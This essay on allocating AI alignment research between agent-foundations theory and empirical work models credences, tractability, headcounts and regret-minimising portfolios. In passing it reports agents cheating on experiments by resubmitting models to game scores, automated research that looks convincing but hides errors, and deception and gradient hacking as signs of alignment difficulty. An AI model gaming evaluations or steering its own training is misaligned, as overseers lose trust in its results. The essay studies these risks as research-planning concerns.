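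People who have thought about alignment for years disagree greatly about how hard it is. Hubinger is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. MIRI's leaders are convinced that theory is necessary. A range for h from 0.03 to 0.9 covers both views and extends to both sides of the break-even point. The events of 2026 give neither side much reason to change its mind.

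### Which kind of research AI speeds up

In the model's starting values, empirical work is ten times as tractable as theory. AI may have widened this gap, because it is most useful where researchers can check results quickly. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people. Starting the automated researchers with a human idea did not improve their results, so on these problems people were needed more to build the tests than to suggest directions.

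*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated experimenters to improve methods for checking AI's work, including scalable oversight, interpretability and the detection of scheming. If this succeeded, automation could extend from easily scored problems to ones that are harder to score. Empirical work would benefit first from faster experiments and then from better ways to judge them.

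AI has become more useful for theory too. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has independently verified the whole collection, and OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. But even if a tenth of the manuscripts were wrong, AI would clearly be able to do much of the work that remains once somebody has stated a problem precisely.

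The bottleneck in agent foundations may be choosing definitions, which comes before proving theorems. The crucial step in logical induction was defining sensible odds. Lean can confirm that an algorithm satisfies this definition, but not that the definition is the right one for a safe AI. Faster proofs would still help somewhat, because a theorist could discover within hours that a proposed definition has absurd consequences. But they would not show that a definition that passes this test applies to the systems companies build.

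The effect on tractability depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. In the illustration below, AI does not speed up the choice of definitions in theoretical work or the 30% of an experimenter's time spent on judgement, but it makes every other part of research ten times as fast. Experiments then go 2.7 times as fast overall.

| Theorist's time spent on definitions | Speed-up of theory | Relative tractability of experiments (10 before) |
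|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 times | 22 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 15 |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 7.6 |
| None | 10 times | 2.7 |

Theory ranks first only if the ratio in the last column is below about 3.5. On these assumptions, that would require theorists to spend no more than 3% of their time on definitions, which is hard to believe.

However, experiments may not speed up this much. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run was short. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make every test slower and more expensive. If this prevented experiments from speeding up at all, theory could rank first even if theorists spent about a quarter of their time on definitions.

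Faster alignment research helps little if its mistakes go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Much of the work is vague and hard to supervise, so results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe.

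This danger affects both agendas. A proof checker catches false steps but not irrelevant theorems, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether the test misses the real danger. Chen and colleagues already saw signs of the problem in their experiments, where monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by an agent that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

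Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people should keep working on the hard parts themselves, because otherwise they will not know what to ask an automated researcher to do or how to tell whether it is doing well. This is particularly true of theory, where people's main task may be to recognise a good definition.

Automation could also make an added human experimenter less valuable. If every experimenter, including the newcomer, directs the same number of agents, the newcomer still enlarges the field by the same percentage. But if agents work without human direction, the field is much larger and the newcomer adds a smaller percentage to it. Agents doing the work of 2,000 experimenters would bring the total from 1,000 to 3,000, just past the break-even point of 2,900. Theory would then rank slightly above experimental work, unless agents also did a similar share of the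 theoretical work.

No study has measured the relative tractability of the two agendas. The expert survey's ratings can't be converted into a ratio, and theoretical research has a mixed record that includes both logical induction and MIRI's failed 2017 programme. A ratio between 3 and 30 seems reasonable, and evidence from automation so far points to the upper half of that range. A ratio of 3 would be barely past the break-even point.

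### How many people work on each agenda

The available headcounts differ enough to change the ranking, even though headcount should be the easiest input to measure. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active technical organisations with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, about twice its author's estimate for 2022. Only eight of the 620 belong to groups labelled "agent foundations": five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The analysis lists MIRI's ten staff as a closed group.

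Eight is too low for foundational work as a whole, because the list leaves out most independent researchers, such as Abram Demski, and puts some theorists under other labels. The *Shallow review* gives no figure for agent foundations itself, but its estimates for eight other theoretical agendas, including natural abstractions and tiling agents, add up to between 14 and 73 people. Some of them work on the theory of neural networks, not of agents in general, and the total counts a few people twice, including John Wentworth, who appears under two of the agendas.

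The number of experimenters is also uncertain. The field-growth analysis counts 90 safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, mostly in the teams that train models after their initial training on text. Replacing the 90 with 500 raises the estimated size of the field to roughly 1,000, the model's starting value. But many of these people would be improving the product anyway, so their work could add little safety benefit.

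Both sources are rough. The field-growth analysis lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. Each entry in the *Shallow review* took about two hours, and a commenter from AE Studio reported that AE Studio's entry listed the group's papers under titles that did not exist.

A commenter on the field-growth analysis raised a more basic objection, that it counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses the many academics who do relevant work without using the label. He knew this from his own field, technical safety in academia, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" programmes. The author agreed that the staff total was only a proxy for the size of the field.

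The next table puts different counts into the formula, with experiments ten times as tractable. The academic rows add 2,000 experimenters, on the assumption that 10,000 academics work on related problems such as robustness and that each contributes a fifth as much as a dedicated safety researcher.

| What the count includes | Theorists | Experimenters | f/e that theory needs | Leader at the starting f/e of 0.17 |
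|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-foundations groups and all other listed staff | 8 | 612 | 0.13 | Theory |
| Low estimate for theory, company teams in full | 14 | 1,000 | 0.14 | Theory |
| High estimate for theory, company teams in full | 73 | 1,000 | 0.73 | Experiments |
| Model's starting values | 50 | 1,000 | 0.50 | Experiments |
| Academic experimenters added (illustrative) | 50 | 3,000 | 0.17 | Nearly tied |
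| Academics added to both (illustrative) | 150 | 3,000 | 0.50 | Experiments |

Counting academics only on the experimental side makes theory look three times as neglected relative to experiments. This would be a mistake because universities also employ people who work on decision theory, learning theory and the philosophy of agency. If academic work enlarges both fields in the same proportion, the ranking does not change. A funder who includes indirect work in the headcount should not also lower tractability to account for it, because that would count the same work twice.

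The first row shows that the choice of label can matter as much as a large change in beliefs about AGI. It does not prove that theory should get the next grant, because the formula is also unreliable for a field of only eight people.

The gap in staff numbers between empirical work and theory is likely to widen. The field-growth analysis found that technical staff numbers had grown by about 21% a year. If empirical work grew at that rate from 1,000 people while theory stayed at 50, empirical work would pass the break-even point of 2,900 people in less than six years. Theory would then rank above empirical work even if nobody's beliefs about AGI or alignment had changed.

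New funding for theory could prevent this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In the first round, it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, including work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for applicants, orders the research priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity.

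Much of this theory concerns the kinds of AI systems that companies already build. AISI asks, for example, which training algorithms and network designs favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. An answer would be useful if AGI is prosaic and aligning it requires theory, but it might not carry over to another paradigm. AISI also helps fund Vanessa Kosoy's more general programme, according to the *Shallow review*.

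If half of the £27 million went to theory and a researcher costs £150,000 a year, that half would pay for 30 theorists for three years. Adding them to the starting 50 would raise the break-even point for h from 0.30 to 0.41, so a funder would need a stronger belief in theory to justify adding more. The effect may not last, because AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

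### Which inputs can reverse the order alone

The ranges below are rough judgements based on this evidence, not survey results. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their starting values. The second-to-last column shows how much the comparison between the agendas changes from one end of that input's range to the other.

| Input | Plausible range | Theory leads if the input is | Change across the range | Can it reverse the order alone? |
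|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, credence in prosaic AGI | 0.5 to 0.95 | below 0.59 | 5-fold | Yes, unless experiments keep much of their value in another paradigm |
| h, credence that prosaic AGI requires theory | 0.03 to 0.9 | above 0.30 | Over 100-fold | Yes, easily |
| u, credence that theory carries over | 0.1 to 0.9 | no value is enough | 2-fold | No |
| tE/tF, relative tractability of experiments | 3 to 30 | below 3.5 | 10-fold | Barely |
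| nF, foundational researchers | 8 to 80 | below 17 | 10-fold | Yes, on narrow definitions of the field |
| nE, empirical researchers | 600 to 3,000 | above 2,900 | 5-fold | Barely, and only with academics or AI agents included |

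## Divisions of effort that hold up across different beliefs

Either agenda can rank first under plausible values of h, the credence that prosaic AGI requires theory. A funder who cannot settle on one value can divide money or researchers among several agendas. Such a portfolio may do tolerably well whichever beliefs turn out to be right.

### Matching labour to credence

The simplest proposal is to divide labour in proportion to credence. A short essay arguing for work across levels of difficulty gives the example of someone with 75% credence that alignment is hard, 20% that it is easy and 5% that it needs no special effort. According to the essay, this person should want 75% of the field's labour to go into worst-case alignment. This is meant as a rough rule, to be adjusted for timelines and each researcher's strengths.

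Logarithmic returns make it possible to check the rule. Let s be the share of researchers who work on theory. Apart from a constant, the value of the portfolio is

f·tF·log₂(s) + e·tE·log₂(1 − s),

where f and e are the probabilities that theory and experiments decide the outcome, and tF and tE are their tractabilities per doubling. At the best share, moving one more researcher in either direction gains nothing, so f·tF/s equals e·tE/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

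best share for theory = f·tF ÷ (e·tE + f·tF).

If returns are logarithmic and the two agendas are equally tractable, tF and tE cancel and the best share is f/(e + f), the relative credence in theory. Labour should then be divided in proportion to credence, excluding the 5% credence in the easiest case, where no work is needed. Worst-case alignment would get 75/95 of the labour, or 79%.

Other assumptions give very different shares for the same credences.

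| Returns to added researchers | Worst-case share, equal tractability | Worst-case share if that work is a tenth as tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% |
| Square root | 93% | 12% |
| Logarithmic | 79% | 27% |

The faster returns diminish, the more evenly the field should divide its effort. The rule also applies only if success would be equally valuable on both sides. Under logarithmic returns, if one project is ten times as likely to succeed as another but would do a tenth as much good, the two should get equal shares.

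In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) studied how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods. In one of his models, each method's chance of success rises quickly as the first scientists join, then levels off at a maximum. Suppose 100 scientists are divided between a method with a maximum of 60% and another with a maximum of 20%. Dividing them in proportion to these maximums would put 75 on the better method. If each added scientist closes about 5% of the remaining gap to the maximum, only 61 should work on the better method, because its chance of success is by then close to its maximum. If each closes only 1%, all 100 should work on it.

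### A share for two sets of beliefs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Experiments are ten times as tractable as theory, and u, the credence that today's theory carries over to another paradigm, is 0.5. One set of beliefs is confident in today's methods, with p (the credence in prosaic AGI) at 0.95 and h at 0.05. This makes e about 0.90 and f about 0.07, so theory's best share of researchers is 0.0725 ÷ (9.025 + 0.0725), or 0.8%. The other set is more doubtful, with p at 0.7 and h at 0.5. This makes e 0.35 and f 0.5, so theory's best share is 0.5 ÷ (3.5 + 0.5), or 12.5%. Under the second set, theory is more likely than experiments to decide the outcome, but its best share is still small because progress on it is so slow.

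Regret is how much worse a portfolio does than the best portfolio for the beliefs that turn out to be right. If s* is the best share for those beliefs, the regret of choosing s instead is

f·tF·log₂(s*/s) + e·tE·log₂((1 − s*)/(1 − s)).

With tF set to 1, one unit of regret equals the gain from doubling the number of theorists when theory is certain to decide the outcome.

| Theory's share | Regret if the confident beliefs are right | Regret if the doubtful beliefs are right |
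|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0 | 1.35 |
| 4.4% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12.5% | 1.35 | 0 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 1.8 |

The theory share with the smallest worst-case regret is about 4.4%. If the confident beliefs are right, this share puts too few people on experiments, which loses 0.48 units, but the additional theorists recover 0.18. If the doubtful beliefs are right, the shortage of theorists loses 0.75 units, but the additional experimenters recover 0.45. The regret is 0.30 units in both cases. Any smaller share would increase the regret if the doubtful beliefs are right, and any larger share would increase it if the confident beliefs are right.

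The model starts with a field of 1,050 people, 50 of them theorists, and 4.4% of that field is 46. The answer depends heavily on tractability, so the similarity between these numbers doesn't show that the present division is about right.

| Tractability of experiments relative to theory | Best share, confident beliefs | Best share, doubtful beliefs | Share with the smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
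| 1 | 7.4% | 59% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 32% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

A ratio anywhere from 3 to 30 is plausible, so the "robust" number of theorists in this field could be 137 or 16. The 4.4% share protects a funder who is wrong about p and h, but not one who is wrong about how fast theory advances.

If tractability is also uncertain, a funder has to decide whether the doubt is about theory or experiments, as well as how far apart their tractabilities could be. If the ratio could be anything from 3 to 30 because nobody knows how tractable theory is, the share with the smallest worst-case regret is about 10.5%. If the uncertainty is about experiments instead, it is 3.6%. The two shares differ because regret measures absolute losses, which gives more weight to the cases in which research achieves more.

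In this example, theory gets researchers only because of diminishing returns. If each added experimenter were always worth ten times as much as an added theorist, before allowing for the credences, every researcher would be better used on experiments under both sets of beliefs, and theory's share with the smallest regret would be zero.

### Averaging over beliefs or minimising regret

A funder could instead give each set of beliefs a weight and maximise the expected value. Because the tractabilities here are fixed, the funder can do this by averaging e and f across the sets and putting the averages into the share formula. With equal weights, theory's share is 4.4%, which happens to match the regret calculation. With 90% weight on the confident beliefs, it falls to 1.3%, and with 90% on the doubtful beliefs, it rises to 10%.

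Averaging requires weights, but there may be no good grounds for choosing them. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) argues that planners often lack a credible probability distribution and should minimise their maximum regret instead. A choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every state the planner considers possible.

Manski's main example is a health planner who must divide similar patients between two treatments without knowing which is better. A planner who averages over the possible states and cares only about average welfare gives everyone the treatment with the higher expected benefit. A planner who minimises regret splits the patients, because giving everyone the same treatment is the worst choice in some states. If the largest possible welfare loss from wrongly giving everyone treatment A is three times that from wrongly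 giving everyone B, this planner gives B to 75% of the patients. When research has logarithmic returns, however, averaging also leads to a split.

Minimising regret ignores how likely each set of beliefs is. Suppose the funder also considers a third set, with p at 0.7 and h at 0.9, close to the views of MIRI's leaders about the need for theory. Theory's share rises from 4.4% to about 11%, however unlikely the funder thinks the third set is. A funder who doesn't assign weights still has to decide which beliefs are too implausible to include, and that decision can matter as much as the weights would.

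The ranking can also depend on an option that the funder rejects. The next table gives illustrative values for three all-or-nothing choices.

| Choice | Value if experiments suffice | Value if theory is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 8 | 2 |
| Theory | 3 | 6 |
| Campaign for a halt | 0 | 12 |

If only experiments and theory are available, their greatest regrets are 4 and 5, so the funder picks experiments. If a campaign for a halt becomes available, the greatest regrets are 10 for experiments, 6 for theory and 8 for the campaign. The funder switches to theory, though nothing about experiments or theory has changed. This violates Chernoff's condition, under which an option that is acceptable on a long menu should stay acceptable when other options are removed. The university problem set *Decisions Under Ignorance* illustrates a violation with a diner who chooses chocolate cake,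 learns that there is no ice cream and switches to lemon cake. Readers then have to show that minimising regret can lead to the same behaviour.

"Robust" can also mean having the best guaranteed result. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of a paper on investment, recommends roughly equal shares for a planner who wants to maximise the minimum expected value when the options are all highly, and about equally, ambiguous. In the example with two sets of beliefs, an even split would have a regret of 8.5 if the confident beliefs were right, far more than either funder would risk by following their own beliefs.

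A funder who can defend even rough weights should average, then use the regret calculation to check how bad a mistake would be. When the two methods give similar shares, as they do here with equal weights, the choice between them matters less than the estimate of tractability.

### Who should diversify

Victoria Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knows what future AI systems will be like. She focused on assumptions about how similar advanced AI will be to current systems. Researchers who expect close similarity tend to run experiments on today's systems, while those who expect less similarity have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions.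 She considered MIRI's controversial work "quite useful" because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

Krakovna's argument helps a funder decide which assumptions deserve some work, but not how much each deserves. She listed neglected assumptions between the two extremes, such as that advanced AI will only partly resemble current systems, or that it will consist of many separately trained parts. A portfolio of language-model experiments and agent foundations could miss both possibilities.

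One interpretability researcher objected to a similar argument that compared AI safety to finance. Investors diversify to reduce variance and will give up some expected return to do so. In AI safety the goal is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so variance doesn't matter in itself. The best division of effort depends instead on how much each added person achieves and where that person is most productive. If alignment research reduces risk only once it is fully mature, each added person could achieve more than the last, and it could be right to concentrate on the likeliest path to AGI. The researcher still thought diversity was probably good on balance because of the information it provides.

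The objection is correct about variance, but the optimal-share formula doesn't assume a dislike of variance. It favours a split because the first researchers in a field achieve more than later ones. If returns increase instead, the recommendation is to concentrate effort. In Kitcher's second model, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of workers. If the whole community is too small for even one method to reach its full potential, everyone should join the more promising one.

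A split that is best for the field as a whole is not necessarily best for each researcher or donor. A single researcher can't usefully spend 4.4% of their time on theory, and most donors are too small to change either area's marginal returns. Manski makes the same distinction between a clinician, who must choose one dose for each patient, and a health agency, which can give different doses to different patients.

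Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 46 theorists for every 1,000 experimenters, but the field has 1,000 experimenters and only 20 theorists. The next theorist is then worth 2.3 times as much as the next experimenter, so a donor who can pay for one person should pay for a theorist. Splitting the gift in the target proportion, with 4.4% for theorists and 95.6% for experimenters, would put most of the money where it achieves less. Hiring the 26 missing theorists at £150,000 each would cost £3.9 million a year. A funder able to hire 200 people should hire those 26 first and divide the remaining 174 places in the target proportion, for a total of about 34 theorists and 166 experimenters.

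Large funders have the strongest reason to diversify. Open Philanthropy argued that it should spread its money across whole causes, such as animal welfare and global health, because a funder of its size would soon meet diminishing returns in any one of them.

To follow the rule for small donors, a donor needs to know what others fund. If theory already has 50 people, it is slightly over the target, so the same donor should hire an experimenter. If many donors notice a shortage at once and do not tell each other, they may overshoot the target.

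Scientists can also spread out without a planner. In Kitcher's model, scientists who care only about winning a prize avoid crowded methods because they would share the chance of winning with more rivals. If returns level off quickly as people join a method, the scientists end up divided roughly in proportion to each method's prospects. But if a method needs a critical mass, one person gains nothing by moving to it alone, so several have to move together, as they do when the head of a laboratory changes direction. A small gift to a tiny field could fail for the same reason, however far below its target the field is.

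### A grant for blue-sky research

Ryan Kidd runs MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, and distributes grants through the funding platform Manifund. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps academics from other disciplines contribute to AI safety. Kidd described most of PIBBSS's research as "blue sky" work that could be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, though he thought some of it had a low chance of paying off.

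Kidd preferred the MATS portfolio as an overall strategy, with about half basic research, such as interpretability and agent foundations, and half applied. But AI companies and MATS were already supporting a great deal of other work, and some large funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability. He therefore thought PIBBSS was filling a gap, reasoning that suits a small donor. He gave only the minimum the project needed to go ahead, because he doubted his money would make much difference to PIBBSS's already large budget and wanted to leave time for other donors to consider the project.

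Kidd said in the comments that agent foundations seemed most useful to him in two situations. AI progress might stall, leaving enough time to design a highly reliable agent. Or developers might build AI good enough to do alignment research, and governments might then impose a moratorium on superintelligence while that AI worked on the problem. Existing theory would help people judge the AI's work.

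A critic doubted that developers would use theory even if it succeeded. The critic argued that the leading approaches rely on gradual progress because it would make alignment much easier, and that developers would probably continue with them whether or not theorists had prepared something for a faster takeoff. The critic saw two unlikely exceptions: evidence of fast progress strong enough to stop developers, or a theoretical method that beat the usual ones even under gradual progress. The critic added that a low probability of success did not mean such work had little value at the margin.

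An illustrative calculation of theory's share under these positions uses the model's starting values of 0.81 for e and 0.14 for f. It assumes that theory achieves nothing without extra time and that, given extra time, theory is a third as tractable as experiments.

| Illustrative case | Best share for theory |
|---|---|
| A stall or moratorium is certain | 5.4% |
| It has a 25% chance | 1.4% |
| It has a 25% chance, and developers would use the theory in one case out of five | 0.3% |

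Kidd's reasons therefore support giving theory a small share of effort now and a larger one if a moratorium becomes likely. The critic's doubt that developers would adopt a theoretical method cuts the share by about four-fifths. More progress on theory would not remove that doubt, but research on how developers could adopt such a method might.

The critic also thought people should hold off on slow projects until they knew they had the time. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission-hedge AI progress* offers another argument for waiting, comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AGI is far away, someone else may well draw the crucial idea later, so finding it today makes less difference. For example, if other people have a 5% chance of finding an idea each year, they have a 37% chance of finding it within nine years and a 79% chance within 30 years. Long timelines give theory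 more time to succeed but reduce what any one early theorist adds. The argument assumes there will still be other theorists, which is less certain if every funder waits.

The critic was persuaded more by the prospect of overseeing AI's own foundational research than by the hope of a stall. How much human progress now would help with that oversight depends on how quickly people lose the ability to judge ideas as those ideas get further beyond their own. If they lose it quickly, a little progress now would not help them judge much of what AI produces later.

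PIBBSS is an imperfect test of these arguments because it also supports work outside agent foundations. Kidd's favourite examples included research on logical updatelessness, a topic in decision theory, and a proposal to use tort law to make AI companies liable for harm to the long-term future.

### Work that helps on either view

Some research could be useful whether or not theory proves necessary. For example, basic science of how neural networks learn could improve experiments and contribute to a theory. Another of Kidd's favourites was Adam Shai's work interpreting neural networks with computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction that began in physics.

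The next table shows the value of this flexibility. It uses the confident and doubtful beliefs, with 1,000 experimenters and 50 theorists already at work. The values are on an arbitrary scale, and the third researcher is half as useful as a specialist in each role.

| Added researcher (illustrative) | Value, confident beliefs | Value, doubtful beliefs | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 90.3 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
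| Theorist | 14.5 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Half as useful in each role | 52.4 | 67.5 | 37.9 |

The flexible researcher has by far the lowest regret, but a funder with two posts to fill could do exactly as well by hiring one experimenter and one theorist. Two flexible researchers are a better choice only if each is more than half as useful as a specialist in each role. Basic science meets this condition if the same finding serves both purposes, as a theory of generalisation might, but not if a project merely combines routine experiments with unrelated mathematics.

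This hedge protects mainly against being wrong about h. If AGI comes from a different paradigm, both the science of neural networks and the experiments may lose much of their value. Krakovna points out that tests on current systems can still teach general lessons when future systems are different, so some of the value may remain. Better understanding of how networks learn could also help developers build more capable ones, and this harm would make the research less valuable under both sets of beliefs.

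Research that suits both views can also drift towards whichever one attracts more funding, and then it no longer serves as a hedge. Kidd worried that PIBBSS was turning towards mainstream interpretability, which might make it easier to fund but would leave fewer places for unusual ideas.

### Keeping a small group of theorists

A funder who expects little from theory today might still pay for a few theorists so that the field could expand later. In geology, for example, calculations in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to show that no available force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks the scientific community was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time favoured their opponents. The case shows that such minorities can matter, but people remember this one because it turned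 out to be right, so it isn't evidence of how often they do.

The benefit of keeping a reserve of theorists depends on how fast the field could grow from different starting points. Suppose each theorist can train one newcomer every two years and a serious programme needs 80 people. A group of ten would reach that size in six years, but a group of two would need almost eleven. If a moratorium lasted ten years, the larger group would have four years to run the full programme, while the smaller group would still be growing when it ended. If AI progress stalled for 30 years, the difference of less than five years would matter much less. The reserve is therefore most useful when the world gains a moderate amount of time, and it is no use if AGI arrives before anyone decides to expand.

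A funder who puts off paying for a large theoretical programme still needs to keep a reserve of people who could teach it. Kidd estimates that training people who can connect exploratory theory with experiments takes 12 to 24 months, compared with ten weeks for the main MATS programme, and that AI safety employers have little demand for them. A reserve that depends on ordinary hiring could therefore disappear even if most funders want it to exist.

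The reserve may achieve little before it expands if its field needs a critical mass of researchers. In Kitcher's model of such fields, a method that needs 200 people to reach its full potential would achieve 0.7% of it with ten people, 13% with 46 and 50% with 100. The 46 theorists recommended by the regret calculation could then be too many for a group meant only to preserve skills, but too few for a programme meant to produce results. Doubling them to 92 would more than triple the output, to 44%. A funder who accepts this model should choose between a group of perhaps ten and a programme of more than 100, and judge the small group by whether its members can still teach newcomers and recognise good work.

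Members of a group this small may also come to share the same mistaken assumptions or stop paying attention to evidence from real systems, and output figures wouldn't reveal either problem. Regular visits from experimenters would help with both and give more people a chance to notice if a theoretical idea had become useful.

### Research that would settle h

A third hedge is to find out whether prosaic AGI requires theory. The regret calculation gives an upper limit on what this is worth. A funder who keeps 4.4% of the field on theory loses 0.30 units whichever set of beliefs is right, and could avoid this loss by learning which set is right. Using the average of the two sets, avoiding the loss is about as valuable as adding 34 experimenters to 1,000. Learning h alone would be worth less, because the two sets also differ on p. The question therefore deserves some dedicated research, but probably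 not a large part of the field's budget.

Ordinary incidents are a slow way to learn whether alignment requires theory. If the chance of a serious incident is 70% when theory is necessary and 60% when experiments suffice, as in the earlier illustration, it would take about 14 independent incidents to move someone from even odds to 90% confidence that theory is necessary. Real incidents often have common causes, so it would take more of them.

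Funders could do better by agreeing beforehand on what would change their minds. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes what researchers should expect to see at different levels of difficulty, from simple reward hacking to deception and gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training. Funders could choose a few of these observations, decide how much each would change theory's share, and then pay independent teams to look for them. They might, for example, raise that share from 4% to 12% if several teams found that weak-to-strong oversight kept failing at the same point.

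Manski recommends a similar process for medicine, which he calls adaptive diversification. A health agency divides patients between treatments and uses the results to adjust the shares for the next group. This works less well for research agendas, because each group of patients produces results, whereas theoretical work may produce none for years even if it is on the right track. Funders would learn about h mainly from experimental work, and should be careful not to treat a few years without theoretical results as a negative result.

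The hedge fails if the decisive evidence comes only from systems too powerful to experiment on safely. It also fails if that evidence comes too late to start a long theoretical project, which is one reason to combine the hedge with a reserve of theorists who could begin at once.
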